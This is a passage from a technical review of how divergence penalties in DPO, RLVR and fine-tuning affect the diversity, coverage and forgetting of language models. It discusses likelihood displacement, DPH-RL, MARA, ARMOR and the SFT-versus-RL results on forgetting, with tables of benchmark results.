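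Kim and colleagues' comparison includes a chi-squared version of f-DPO based on this work. It won 72.0% of comparisons with the base model, almost the same as DPO's 71.5%, but its entropy was only 2.37. The low entropy is unexpected, because at equal β the exact solution leaves a disfavoured answer with more probability than DPO does. In the 90/10 example with a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the rare answer keeps a probability of about 0.22%, compared with 0.075% under reverse KL. One possible reason for the low entropy is that the new loss multiplies the gradient of each reply's log probability by 1 + u, so it more strongly favours preferred replies that have already become more likely.

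### When the preferred answer also loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies, so it can fall while both replies become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred reply's probability. They distinguish benign cases, where the probability moves to replies that are just as good, from catastrophic ones, where it moves to much worse replies.

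They produced both kinds with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" more likely. Since there was only one prompt, conflict between training examples could not have caused these drops.

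Razin and colleagues explain displacement using the vectors that a model uses to score tokens. Training moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, their vectors mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning. Any other token whose vector points in that direction becomes more likely. For longer replies, they derive a similarity score from the model's internal states and use it to find the pairs that cause the most displacement.

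The effect can weaken a behaviour that training was meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs in which the preferred reply refused an unsafe request, and its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many pairs contained two similar refusals, so probability moved from refusing to complying. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term. The same could plausibly happen to hedging if both replies in a pair express doubt and the rater just prefers the wording of one.

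A fall in the preferred reply's probability is not always bad, since the model should move away from both replies if both are bad. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preference pair does not show whether both replies are good, both are bad, or only one is good. DPO will push down the rejected reply even if both are correct and the rejected one is a rarer way of answering. The paper proposes adding ratings of how much better the preferred reply is.

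In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) try to address displacement by changing the generator f. They show that the f-DPO derivation does not require f to be convex. If f is smooth and its slope has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity. They also propose that f should reach its minimum at u = 1 or above, to avoid favouring lower probabilities for the replies in the data. Their method, SquaredPO, uses ½(ln u)², which meets both conditions.

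The condition on the generator's minimum cannot determine whether a loss causes displacement, because adding a multiple of u − 1 to a generator moves its minimum without changing the divergence or the f-DPO loss. For example, reverse KL can be written in two ways that give the same DPO loss: u ln u, which has its minimum at about 0.37 and fails the condition, and u ln u − u + 1, which has its minimum at 1 and meets it.

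The shape of the slope is more informative. For each loss, the table gives the factor that multiplies the gradient of a reply's log probability, omitting factors shared by both replies in a pair.

| Penalty | u = 10 | u = 1 | u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | 11 | 2 | 1.1 |
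| SquaredPO | −0.13 | 1 | 33 |

When a preferred reply's probability has fallen to a tenth of its value under the base model, SquaredPO pushes it back up 33 times as strongly as DPO does. Once the probability exceeds 2.7 times the base model's value, SquaredPO pushes it down.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred summaries lost probability under both methods, but less under SquaredPO than under DPO. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first pass over the data, 99.6% fell again in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each tuned model's summaries to the base model's.

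| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | Chi-squared plus reverse KL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but barely improved on the base model. All three methods used β = 0.01, but this value affects them very differently. Under SquaredPO, cutting a rejected reply to 1% of its base probability produces a reward gap of 4.6, where the loss is almost flat. To reach the same gap under DPO, the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow by a factor of e⁴⁶⁰. DPO therefore keeps changing the model long after SquaredPO has nearly stopped, and a larger β or a single pass over the data might have prevented much of the decline.

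### Replies that appear in no pair

Pipano and colleagues also prove that the f-DPO loss stays the same if the penalty covers only the replies in the dataset. An f-DPO loss can therefore come from an objective that does not directly penalize losing behaviours absent from the data, which limits what any f-DPO experiment can show about preservation.

Suppose a base model gives two common answers a combined probability of 90% and a rare third answer 10%, and the dataset compares only the common ones. The DPO loss stays the same if the third answer disappears and the other two grow in proportion, or if both common answers become ten times less likely and the third rises to 91%. Other divergences also leave the probabilities undetermined, because the comparison gives one equation and the three answers have two independent probabilities. An exact KL penalty toward the base model, whether forward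 or reverse, would change in both cases.

The theory behind DPO avoids this problem by assuming that the data include enough comparisons between replies. Kim and colleagues show that the probability ratios between replies determine the whole distribution, but only if these ratios connect every reply to the others. Datasets usually have one pair of replies per prompt. If both replies come from the base model, a reply with a probability of one in a thousand appears in only 0.2% of pairs.

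Ranking more replies helps a little. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses five replies per prompt, which gives four independent ratios instead of one. It tests Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The total variation and reverse KL versions did best on ranking and generation quality (the paper's reverse KL is called forward KL in this report). But the divergence in this method separates preferred replies from rejected ones and does not replace the penalty toward the base model. The main experiments by Viano and colleagues and by Pipano and colleagues also used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so even the 2026 results come from small models.

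The probability of an answer outside the preference pairs depends mostly on where training starts, how long it runs and how updates to shared weights affect other answers. Researchers can still measure this in offline experiments by recording the probabilities of specific rare answers before and after tuning. Entropy and distinct-n are not enough, because they can stay high even when a model loses those answers.

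## Reinforcement-learning experiments with different divergences

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each new reply. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code and inspects the result, and usually gives a reward of 1 to a correct reply and 0 to a wrong one.

The same check makes it easy to count the abilities a model has lost. Researchers sample k answers to each test question and record whether at least one is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@k with a large k also counts questions the model solves only occasionally.

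### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and training makes a model better at the easy ones and worse at the hard ones.

| Model | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 10% | 35% | 91% |
| Tuned model | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 57% |

The tuned model is more accurate on a single try, but it has almost lost the ability to solve half of the test problems. Li and colleagues describe this pattern as common in RLVR, citing Yue and colleagues (2025).

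The exact solutions do not predict a decline in Pass@k. When correct replies earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimum under either direction of KL makes correct replies more likely on every training question, so Pass@k should rise for every k. A decline must therefore come from imperfect training or from effects on questions outside the training set. One likely cause is limited sampling. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 replies contain no correct answer. All the replies in such a group earn the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Updates from easier questions also change the shared weights, which can make the rare solution even less likely.

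Pass@k measures how many questions a model can still solve, but it is a poor guide to how varied the solutions are, because a model that solved every question by a single method would score 100%.

### DPH-RL

Li and colleagues designed DPH-RL (Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL) to prevent the decline by changing the divergence. Before training, they sample eight replies to each question from the base model. They classify a question as mastered if at least six of the eight replies are correct for Llama models, or at least seven for Qwen models, and as hard otherwise.

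On hard questions, the model trains on the reward alone, with no KL penalty. On mastered questions, the loss is only a divergence from the base model, computed on the base model's stored replies. With forward KL, this amounts to SFT on those replies.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Bird, a set of database questions that the model answers by writing SQL queries. The training data had 2,248 mastered questions and 6,710 hard ones. They then tested the model on Bird, on a second SQL benchmark called Spider, and on six mathematics tests, although the training included no mathematics. The mathematics column averages Pass@k scores, with k between 8 and 64 depending on the test.

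| Model | Bird, single answer | Bird Pass@16 | Spider Pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in token probabilities and skips questions whose replies all earn the same reward. The reverse KL run used DAPO's settings plus a penalty with β = 0.01, so DAPO is the right baseline for judging the penalty's effect.

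Every method improved single-answer accuracy on Bird and lowered Pass@16 on both SQL tests. The two directions of KL were nearly tied on Bird. The large differences appeared on tasks further from the training data. In mathematics, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon kept the base model's average score, while reverse KL lost about 12 points.

Li and colleagues argue that reverse KL "actively accelerates" the loss of knowledge. However, the reverse KL penalty raised Pass@16 over DAPO by 2.8 points on Bird and 3.9 on Spider. It was worse only in mathematics, by 4.2 points on average, though it scored higher than DAPO on one of the six mathematics tests. Forward KL's small lead over the base model in mathematics depends on the 2024 AIME, where it solved 14 of the 30 questions and the base model solved 12. If it had also solved 12, its mathematics average would have been 59.87.

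Some of the lost answers did not return with more sampling. On Bird, the curves for GRPO and DAPO levelled off at about 75% by 256 samples per question. Both DPH-RL variants ended higher, with reverse KL between the two groups.

When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the results depended on the model. Llama's average Pass@k fell from 55.06 to 51.80 with GRPO and 49.64 with reverse KL, but only to 54.44 with forward KL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose with every method, from 65.39 to 67.71 with GRPO, 68.01 with reverse KL and 70.39 with forward KL. So neither RLVR nor a reverse KL penalty always lowers Pass@k. However, Qwen solved fewer of the 30 questions on the 2025 AIME after training with reverse KL (12) or forward KL (15) than before training (17).

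The differences were also smaller in a larger model. On Spider, a 32-billion-parameter SQL model had a Pass@16 of 93.6 before training, 92.4 after GRPO and 93.3 after DPH-RL with forward KL. There was no reverse KL run at this size.

To test variety directly, Li and colleagues also built a base model that answered SQL questions in five styles, then sampled 32 replies to each question after training. With a reverse KL penalty, most replies had the same style, while forward KL kept much more of the mixture. If the styles were equally accurate, the optimum for either penalty would have kept their original proportions. In that case, reverse KL lost variety because training failed to reach the optimum, and replaying base-model replies helped to prevent this.

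### Direction, samples and prompts changed together

The forward and reverse KL runs differed in much more than the direction of the KL. The reverse KL penalty used the tuned model's current replies to all the training questions, while the forward KL term used stored, correct replies from the base model and covered only mastered questions. The forward KL run also dropped the reward for mastered questions, so its reward training used only the hard ones.

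The reverse KL run may not have minimised reverse KL. Li and colleagues say the run follows the standard GRPO implementation, whose k3 loss has the gradient of a token-level forward KL. If the run used this loss, the two runs differed mainly in where the replies came from.

Li and colleagues also trained models with three members of the α family, which runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. These runs used the same split, β and kind of stored replies as the forward KL run, so they come closest to isolating the effect of direction. At α = 0.2, the mathematics average was 57.90, about three-quarters of the way from the reverse KL run's average to the forward KL run's. Because α = 0.2 is still close to reverse KL, this suggests that the split and the replay caused most of the gap between those two runs.

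The Spider results are more consistent with an effect of direction, because the scores rise steadily with α. But the runs also differ in how strongly they push the model toward the stored replies. If u is the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's, the gradient of a penalty with generator f raises the log probability of each stored reply with weight −u f′(u). This weight is always 1 for forward KL and is (u^(1−α) − u)/α for the α family. The table gives the weights at two values of u.

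| Penalty on stored replies | Weight at u = 1 | Weight at u = 0.1 | Spider Pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 0 | 0.29 | 80.1 | 57.90 |
| α = 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 | 82.5 | 56.62 |
| α = 0.8 | 0 | 0.66 | 83.6 | 58.82 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 1 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

Forward KL pushes up the probability of every stored reply from the first step, before the model has drifted. These initial pushes would cancel on average if the replies were an unfiltered sample from the base model, but Li and colleagues kept only correct replies, so forward KL provides additional training on correct answers. The α penalties have no effect until a reply's probability has changed.

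Changing the regularizer's strength alone can produce differences of this size. When Li and colleagues raised the weight of the Jensen–Shannon term from 0.01 to 0.2, Pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.8 to 84.1. The steady rise with α could therefore reflect the direction of the divergence, the strength of the regularizer or the extra training on correct answers.

The choice of questions to replay mattered at least as much. The next table shows Jensen–Shannon runs with different definitions of a mastered question.

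| Questions replayed | Number | Bird, single answer | Bird Pass@16 | Spider Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 correct | 692 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 87.2 |
| At least 7 of 8 | 1,529 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 87.2 |
| At least 6 of 8 | 2,248 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| At least 5 of 8 | 3,175 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| All questions | 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

The run in the last row used every question for both replay and reward training, including questions that the base model had answered correctly only once in eight tries. It was the only run of the 8-billion-parameter model to exceed the base model's Pass@16 of 75.0 on Bird, though its single-answer accuracy was the lowest of the five. The other runs replayed only questions that the base model already answered reliably. Extending replay to rare successes appears to preserve rare knowledge better than any change of divergence that Li and colleagues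 tried.

Replay also protects less variety than the term "mass-covering" suggests. The forward KL run stored only one reply per question, so it protected a second way of solving a question only if that method appeared in the replies to other questions. The five SQL styles probably survived this way, since all of them would have appeared somewhere in the stored set.

### MARA: changing the target instead of the divergence

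GX-Chen and colleagues instead propose changing the rewards with MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation), so that equally good answers become equally likely.

For each batch, MARA selects the replies whose reward reaches a threshold τ. Among these it picks an anchor z, the reply that the base model considers most likely. The reward of every other good reply y becomes

R(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

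Replies below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. In the 90/10 example with two correct answers and β = 0.1, the rare answer gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22, which makes the two answers equally likely under reverse KL. Under forward KL, the same bonus is slightly too large, and the rare answer's optimal probability would be 62%.

MARA adds the bonus to individual replies, so an answer that can be phrased in many ways ends up with more total probability than one that can be phrased in few. Only replies that the tuned model still produces receive the bonus, so MARA can preserve a rare good answer but cannot recover one that has stopped appearing in the samples.

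GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to answer 1 or 2 at random. Nearly all runs with an ordinary penalty settled on a single answer, while many MARA runs gave both answers almost equally often and were just as accurate in format. Switching to a forward KL penalty did not solve the collapse onto one answer. With either KL direction, MARA produced more varied answers than ordinary training at a similar level of reward.

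This result seems to conflict with DPH-RL, but the two experiments used forward KL differently. DPH-RL replays the base model's replies, so it keeps training on behaviours that the tuned model has stopped producing. A forward KL penalty estimated from the tuned model's samples cannot do that. The standards of success also differ, since DPH-RL aims to retain what the base model could do, while MARA aims for an even spread over good answers, which can mean moving far from the base model.

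For open-ended writing, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from real chatbot conversations, using a reward model to score its replies. They set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. They then sampled ten replies to each prompt in a separate set and scored them with a different reward model.

| Model | Reward on test prompts | Variety of word sequences | Semantic diversity | Distinct replies out of ten |
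|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.166 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.317 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.280 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.451 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.604 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Both MARA models earned more reward than the GRPO and RLOO models and had more varied wording. Semantic diversity, the average distance between numerical representations of the replies' meanings, fell from 0.220 in the base model to between 0.186 and 0.193 in all four tuned models, and the forward KL version of MARA only matched GRPO. Even the GRPO model's replies used more varied word sequences than the base model's but were closer in meaning, so measuring only wording would have shown a gain in diversity.

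The last column estimates how many of the ten replies differ in substance. The forward KL version of MARA scored highest, but it led the base model by 0.61, and each score has a standard error of about 0.25. The table has no row for an ordinary forward KL penalty, so it can't show whether the direction of the KL matters without MARA.

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, also keep reverse KL and change what it pulls toward. They multiply the base model's probabilities by a guide function q, which gives the target

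π(y) ∝ q(y) π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

One version of q is larger where the model is uncertain about its next token, on the theory that a solution could often take another route there. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method improved both Pass@1 and Pass@256 with three reinforcement learning algorithms, so coverage can increase without changing the direction of the divergence.

Lee and colleagues argue against forward KL because it tends to keep probability on replies that earn no reward, which limits Pass@1. The exact solutions support this, since the forward KL optimum keeps more of the base model's mistakes. DPH-RL's forward KL run avoided this problem on Bird, probably because its stored replies contained no mistakes to preserve.

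### ARMOR: penalties that fail late in training

*ARMOR* examined a later stage of training, in which the reward keeps rising but accuracy on new questions falls. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked, then continued training with a reverse KL penalty toward the model at that peak. Because reinforcement learning had already changed that model, the penalty could not preserve any behaviour lost before the peak. The researchers also tried a penalty toward the original pretrained model, but performance deteriorated quickly.

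Reverse-KL penalties with β up to 0.1 only delayed the decline in accuracy. At β = 1, accuracy was stable but no longer improved. *ARMOR* attributes the failure at low β to reverse KL being mode-seeking, citing as evidence that the forward KL from the reference model stayed high.

A comparison of estimators in the same paper complicates this explanation. The main runs put k3 in the loss, and a second set used k2, whose gradient is that of reverse KL. Accuracy followed the same course in both. *ARMOR* presents this as a robustness check, but it also unintentionally tests the direction of the KL, which made little difference when all the replies came from the tuned model. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it does not show whether the two sets of runs kept the same range of solutions.

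The proposed remedy has two parts. The first, called anchor rollout, adds one reply from the reference model to each group of 16. The reference model answers each question four times, and training uses the question only if at least one of those answers is correct and the tuned model's replies include both right and wrong answers. The extra sampling increases the compute needed to generate replies by about 25%. Because the added reply is correct in a group that contains mistakes, training raises its probability.

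This is close in effect to DPH-RL's forward KL term, since both methods train on correct answers from an earlier model. But DPH-RL replays answers to questions the base model has mastered, while ARMOR adds them for questions on which the tuned model still makes errors.

The second part replaces the tuned model's probability in the training loss with a mixture:

α π + (1 − α) π_ref

For the 7-billion-parameter model, α is 15/16, which matches the share of replies that the tuned model writes. (This α is unrelated to the α family.) The mixture changes the clipping limit on each update. Suppose the reference model gives a correct token a probability of 50%, but the tuned model has reduced it to 0.1%. With DAPO's setting, ordinary clipping stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.13% in a round of updates. With the mixture, that limit is about 1.1%, so the model can recover a lost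 token much faster. The mixture also loosens the limit on decreases, so training can suppress a token faster if it occurs in a wrong answer.

With anchors alone, training was stable but reached a lower peak. With the mixture alone, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37% to just above 40% and then collapsed. Together they raised it to 43.0%. Average Pass@16 over three mathematics tests also rose, from 60.5 to 62.3, so the gain in accuracy did not reduce coverage. With a second training algorithm, QAE, Pass@16 was unchanged at 56.8, and scores on two tests of general knowledge and science fell by one to two points.

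These coverage figures compare ARMOR with the peak checkpoint, not with the pretrained model. ARMOR also resets the reference model periodically. For a second model, Qwen3-8B, it reset the reference after every step for the first 180 steps. During that period the anchors came from a nearly current version of the model, so they could not preserve anything it had already lost. *ARMOR* did not test an explicit forward KL penalty on reference-model replies. Its results support sampling from an earlier model more clearly than they support a particular divergence.

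### Three divergences with the same samples

*Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (Chiang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, though with images. The two models, Janus-7B and LlamaGen, generate a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. The team trained three versions of each model, one each with reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, and kept everything else the same. All the training images came from the model being tuned.

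The differences were small. The three Janus models scored about 0.28 on the training reward and were within 0.0011 of one another on every benchmark. Diversity did not follow the usual description of the divergences. For LlamaGen, reverse KL gave the largest perceptual differences between images on all three benchmarks, and forward KL gave the lowest entropy of pixel brightness on all three. For Janus, the order of the divergences varied between measures.

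Chiang and colleagues favour Jensen–Shannon, which had the best score on many of the quality measures. They explain its advantage by the way the penalty enters training, where each token's advantage (its reward relative to the group average) becomes

A − β f′(u)

When the models agree, u is 1 and f′(u) is 1 for reverse KL, −1 for forward KL and 0 for Jensen–Shannon. These constants do not make one divergence stricter than another, although Jensen–Shannon has been described as balanced because it adds none. A constant added to every token's advantage cancels on average, for the same reason that k1 has no average effect in the loss. It can still add noise, and clipping may prevent complete cancellation.

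A simpler explanation is that the Jensen–Shannon penalty is weaker. Its generator in these experiments has half the curvature of either KL generator, and a weaker penalty would produce a slightly higher reward.

This experiment is evidence that the divergence's direction has little effect when the samples come from the tuned model and β is the same. It may be weaker evidence about larger drifts, where the divergences differ more. The results have no error bars. They also lack scores for the untuned models, so we can't tell how much diversity training removed. Image statistics are also a very indirect measure of whether a model preserves rare facts or opinions.

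### Expected reward as a cause of collapse

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* puts the blame on the reward term, which every experiment in this section shares. Its argument starts with a model that chooses among a few outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its reward minus the current average, then

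d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Two correct answers have the same a, so the right-hand side is a(p_i − p_j). While the model still makes mistakes, a is positive, so the more common answer becomes even more likely relative to the other. It receives more reinforcement only because it appears more often.

In the earlier example, the model starts with 90% probability on wrong answers, 9% on the common correct answer and 1% on the rare correct one. If we treat the wrong answers as a single outcome, the common answer goes from nine times as likely as the rare one to about 240 times as likely by the time accuracy reaches 99%. The rare answer's probability rises at first and then falls to about 0.4%.

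The paper calls this an exponential feedback loop that inevitably ends in collapse. With equally correct answers, the drift is slower than exponential because *a* shrinks toward zero as mistakes disappear. The theorem also includes no penalty. With a reverse KL penalty, the optimum keeps the nine-to-one ratio, and exact training would move toward it. The claim that collapse occurs regardless of regularization is therefore too strong, although a penalty with a very small β may be too weak to counter the drift in practice.

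The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome within the group. If 15 of 16 replies are "1" and one is "2", and both are correct, their rewards become 1.07 and 16. A floor on the estimated frequency limits how large the rewards can get, so a floor of 0.2 would reduce the 16 to 5. Without a KL penalty, training then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the 90/10 example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the rare answer would receive one-third of the probability, up from 10%. Like MARA, this method trains toward a new target distribution and does not preserve the base model's. It would also give a substantial share of the probability to any poor answer that earns partial credit.

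The main language-model test used HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid answers, all of which are listed. All the methods included a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. The table gives the share of valid answers that each trained model produced at least once.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
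| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are far larger than any difference between divergences in the other experiments, and did not require changing the direction of KL. But they depend on the settings. On causal graphs, the method recovered only 17.6% with groups of four replies, barely more than GRPO. The table also omits the pretrained model, so it does not show how many of the missing valid answers GRPO lost and how many the pretrained model never gave. The method must also recognise when two replies are the same outcome, which is easy for graphs but hard for essays.

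The paper's drug-design results need more caution. In one task, the new method found 1,478 high-scoring molecules in 5,000 attempts, while a standard method called REINVENT found about one. In GX-Chen and colleagues' version of the task, REINVENT found its first hundred high-scoring molecules in about 1,400 attempts. Differences in set-up may explain REINVENT's better result there, but the first comparison probably used an unusually weak baseline.

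### Isolating the effect of direction

A direct test would compute the forward and reverse KL penalties on the same replies, summing over the full vocabulary at each position, so that only the order of the KL arguments differs. Half of the replies could come from the base model and half from the tuned model, to show whether the effect of KL direction depends on which model wrote them. The base model's replies should include its mistakes, since filtering those out turns a forward KL penalty into training on correct answers.

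A few more runs would extend the DPH-RL experiments into such a test. One would apply reverse KL to the stored replies on mastered questions, the α = 0 case missing from Li and colleagues' series. Another would apply forward KL to the tuned model's replies on all questions, using an estimator whose gradient is known. A third could replay correct answers written by a different model of similar ability. If these answers protected old skills as well as the stored replies do, the benefit would come from practice on correct answers rather than from staying close to the base model.

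Researchers would need to test each penalty at several values of β, so that they could compare models with equal accuracy. They would also need to repeat runs, because one AIME question changes a score by 3.3 points. The most informative measurement would be the probability of particular rare answers before and after training, including answers to questions unrelated to the reward.

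## Forgetting experiments: earlier skills and rare knowledge

A model forgets when training on a new task lowers its performance on earlier ones. Most experiments on forgetting compare SFT with reinforcement learning rather than one penalty with another, and they usually find that SFT causes more forgetting. This seems backwards at first, because SFT minimises a forward KL, which should cover mass, while reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimises a reverse KL, which should seek modes.

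SFT causes forgetting partly because its forward KL is measured against the new training data rather than the base model. But this does not explain why reinforcement learning often causes so little forgetting, even without a penalty.

### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), answering exam questions (MMLU) and combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, on a mathematics benchmark and on two safety benchmarks. For SFT, they used correct replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for each correct reply.

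The table shows the results for the two larger models in percentage points. "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task, and "drop" is the average decline on the other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
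| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO forgot less in all six cases and learned more in three of them, so it did not retain old skills simply by learning less.

Chen and colleagues also tested Self-SFT, which bears more directly on forward KL penalties. Each model generated five replies to every prompt before training, then trained on the correct ones. Apart from the filter, this is a forward KL toward the base model on the training prompts, much like the loss that DPH-RL applies to its stored replies. Self-SFT still caused heavy forgetting. The 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on the other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 points after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. A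 lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes over the data.

Replaying the base model's replies is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. DPH-RL combined replay with reward training on other questions, while Self-SFT trained only on the stored replies.

### Simulations with one and two peaks

To explain their results, Chen and colleagues simulated training with Gaussians. The target had an "old" peak at −3 with 75% of the probability and a "new" peak at 3.5 with the rest. They trained until the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how far its overlap with the old peak had fallen.

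When the model was a single Gaussian that started near the old peak, it had to leave that peak to reach the new one. It lost 0.64 of its overlap under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. This order matches the textbook prediction, though the difference is small.

The order reversed when the model had two Gaussians, one near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5. Forward KL training, which drew its samples only from the new peak, moved probability out of the old peak and reduced the overlap by 0.12. Reverse KL training moved the spare Gaussian to the new peak and left the old peak largely intact.

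The second set-up favours reverse KL. The spare Gaussian already held 25% of the probability, exactly what the new peak needed, so no probability had to move between peaks. It also started only 3 units from its target position. When Chen and colleagues increased the distance from 4 to 6 units, training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting too. The simulation suggests that reinforcement learning retains old skills best when the model already does something close to the new task.

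### The role of on-policy data

GRPO differs from SFT in its KL penalty, how it weights replies, and where the replies come from. Chen and colleagues varied these separately. Removing the KL penalty (β = 0 instead of 0.05) made little difference to the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's comparison between replies, learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually forgot a similarly small amount.

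Changing the source of the SFT data had a much larger effect. When the model generated new training replies at the start of each pass, SFT reached the same accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. SFT on replies saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main protection against forgetting.

The runs without a penalty also show that the penalty's direction cannot explain the low forgetting. Reinforcement learning is equivalent to minimising a reverse KL toward a well-defined target only when β is above zero, yet forgetting stays low at β = 0. A more likely reason is that on-policy training adjusts the probabilities of replies the model already gives, and never trains it to imitate text to which it assigns very low probability.

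### Distance from the base model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also credit on-policy data and propose that it works by keeping the tuned model close to its base. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, using either SFT or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method to compare models that performed equally well on the new task. Scores on six general benchmarks barely changed under reinforcement learning and fell under SFT.

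"RL's Razor" tests what predicts forgetting in a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Further training taught it only to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even label counting as correct for an even digit. The paper measures forgetting by the network's accuracy on clothing after this training.

Forward KL from the base model, averaged over the digit images, predicted forgetting best. A quadratic curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, total variation explained 80%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

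These results come from measuring trained models, without testing a penalty. The gap between 0.96 and 0.93 is too small to give much reason to prefer forward KL as a regularizer, though the results suggest that either direction could serve as a warning sign during training.

The relationship was weaker in Chen and colleagues' language models, where the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52. GRPO training on Countdown gave the small Llama model a forward KL of 70.6 with no loss on other tasks, while Self-SFT on MMLU gave the small Qwen model a forward KL of only 3.0 and a 14-point loss. Comparisons between tasks may be misleading, because KL adds up over the tokens of a reply and some tasks need longer replies. For each model and task, GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drop. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL sometimes caused less forgetting.

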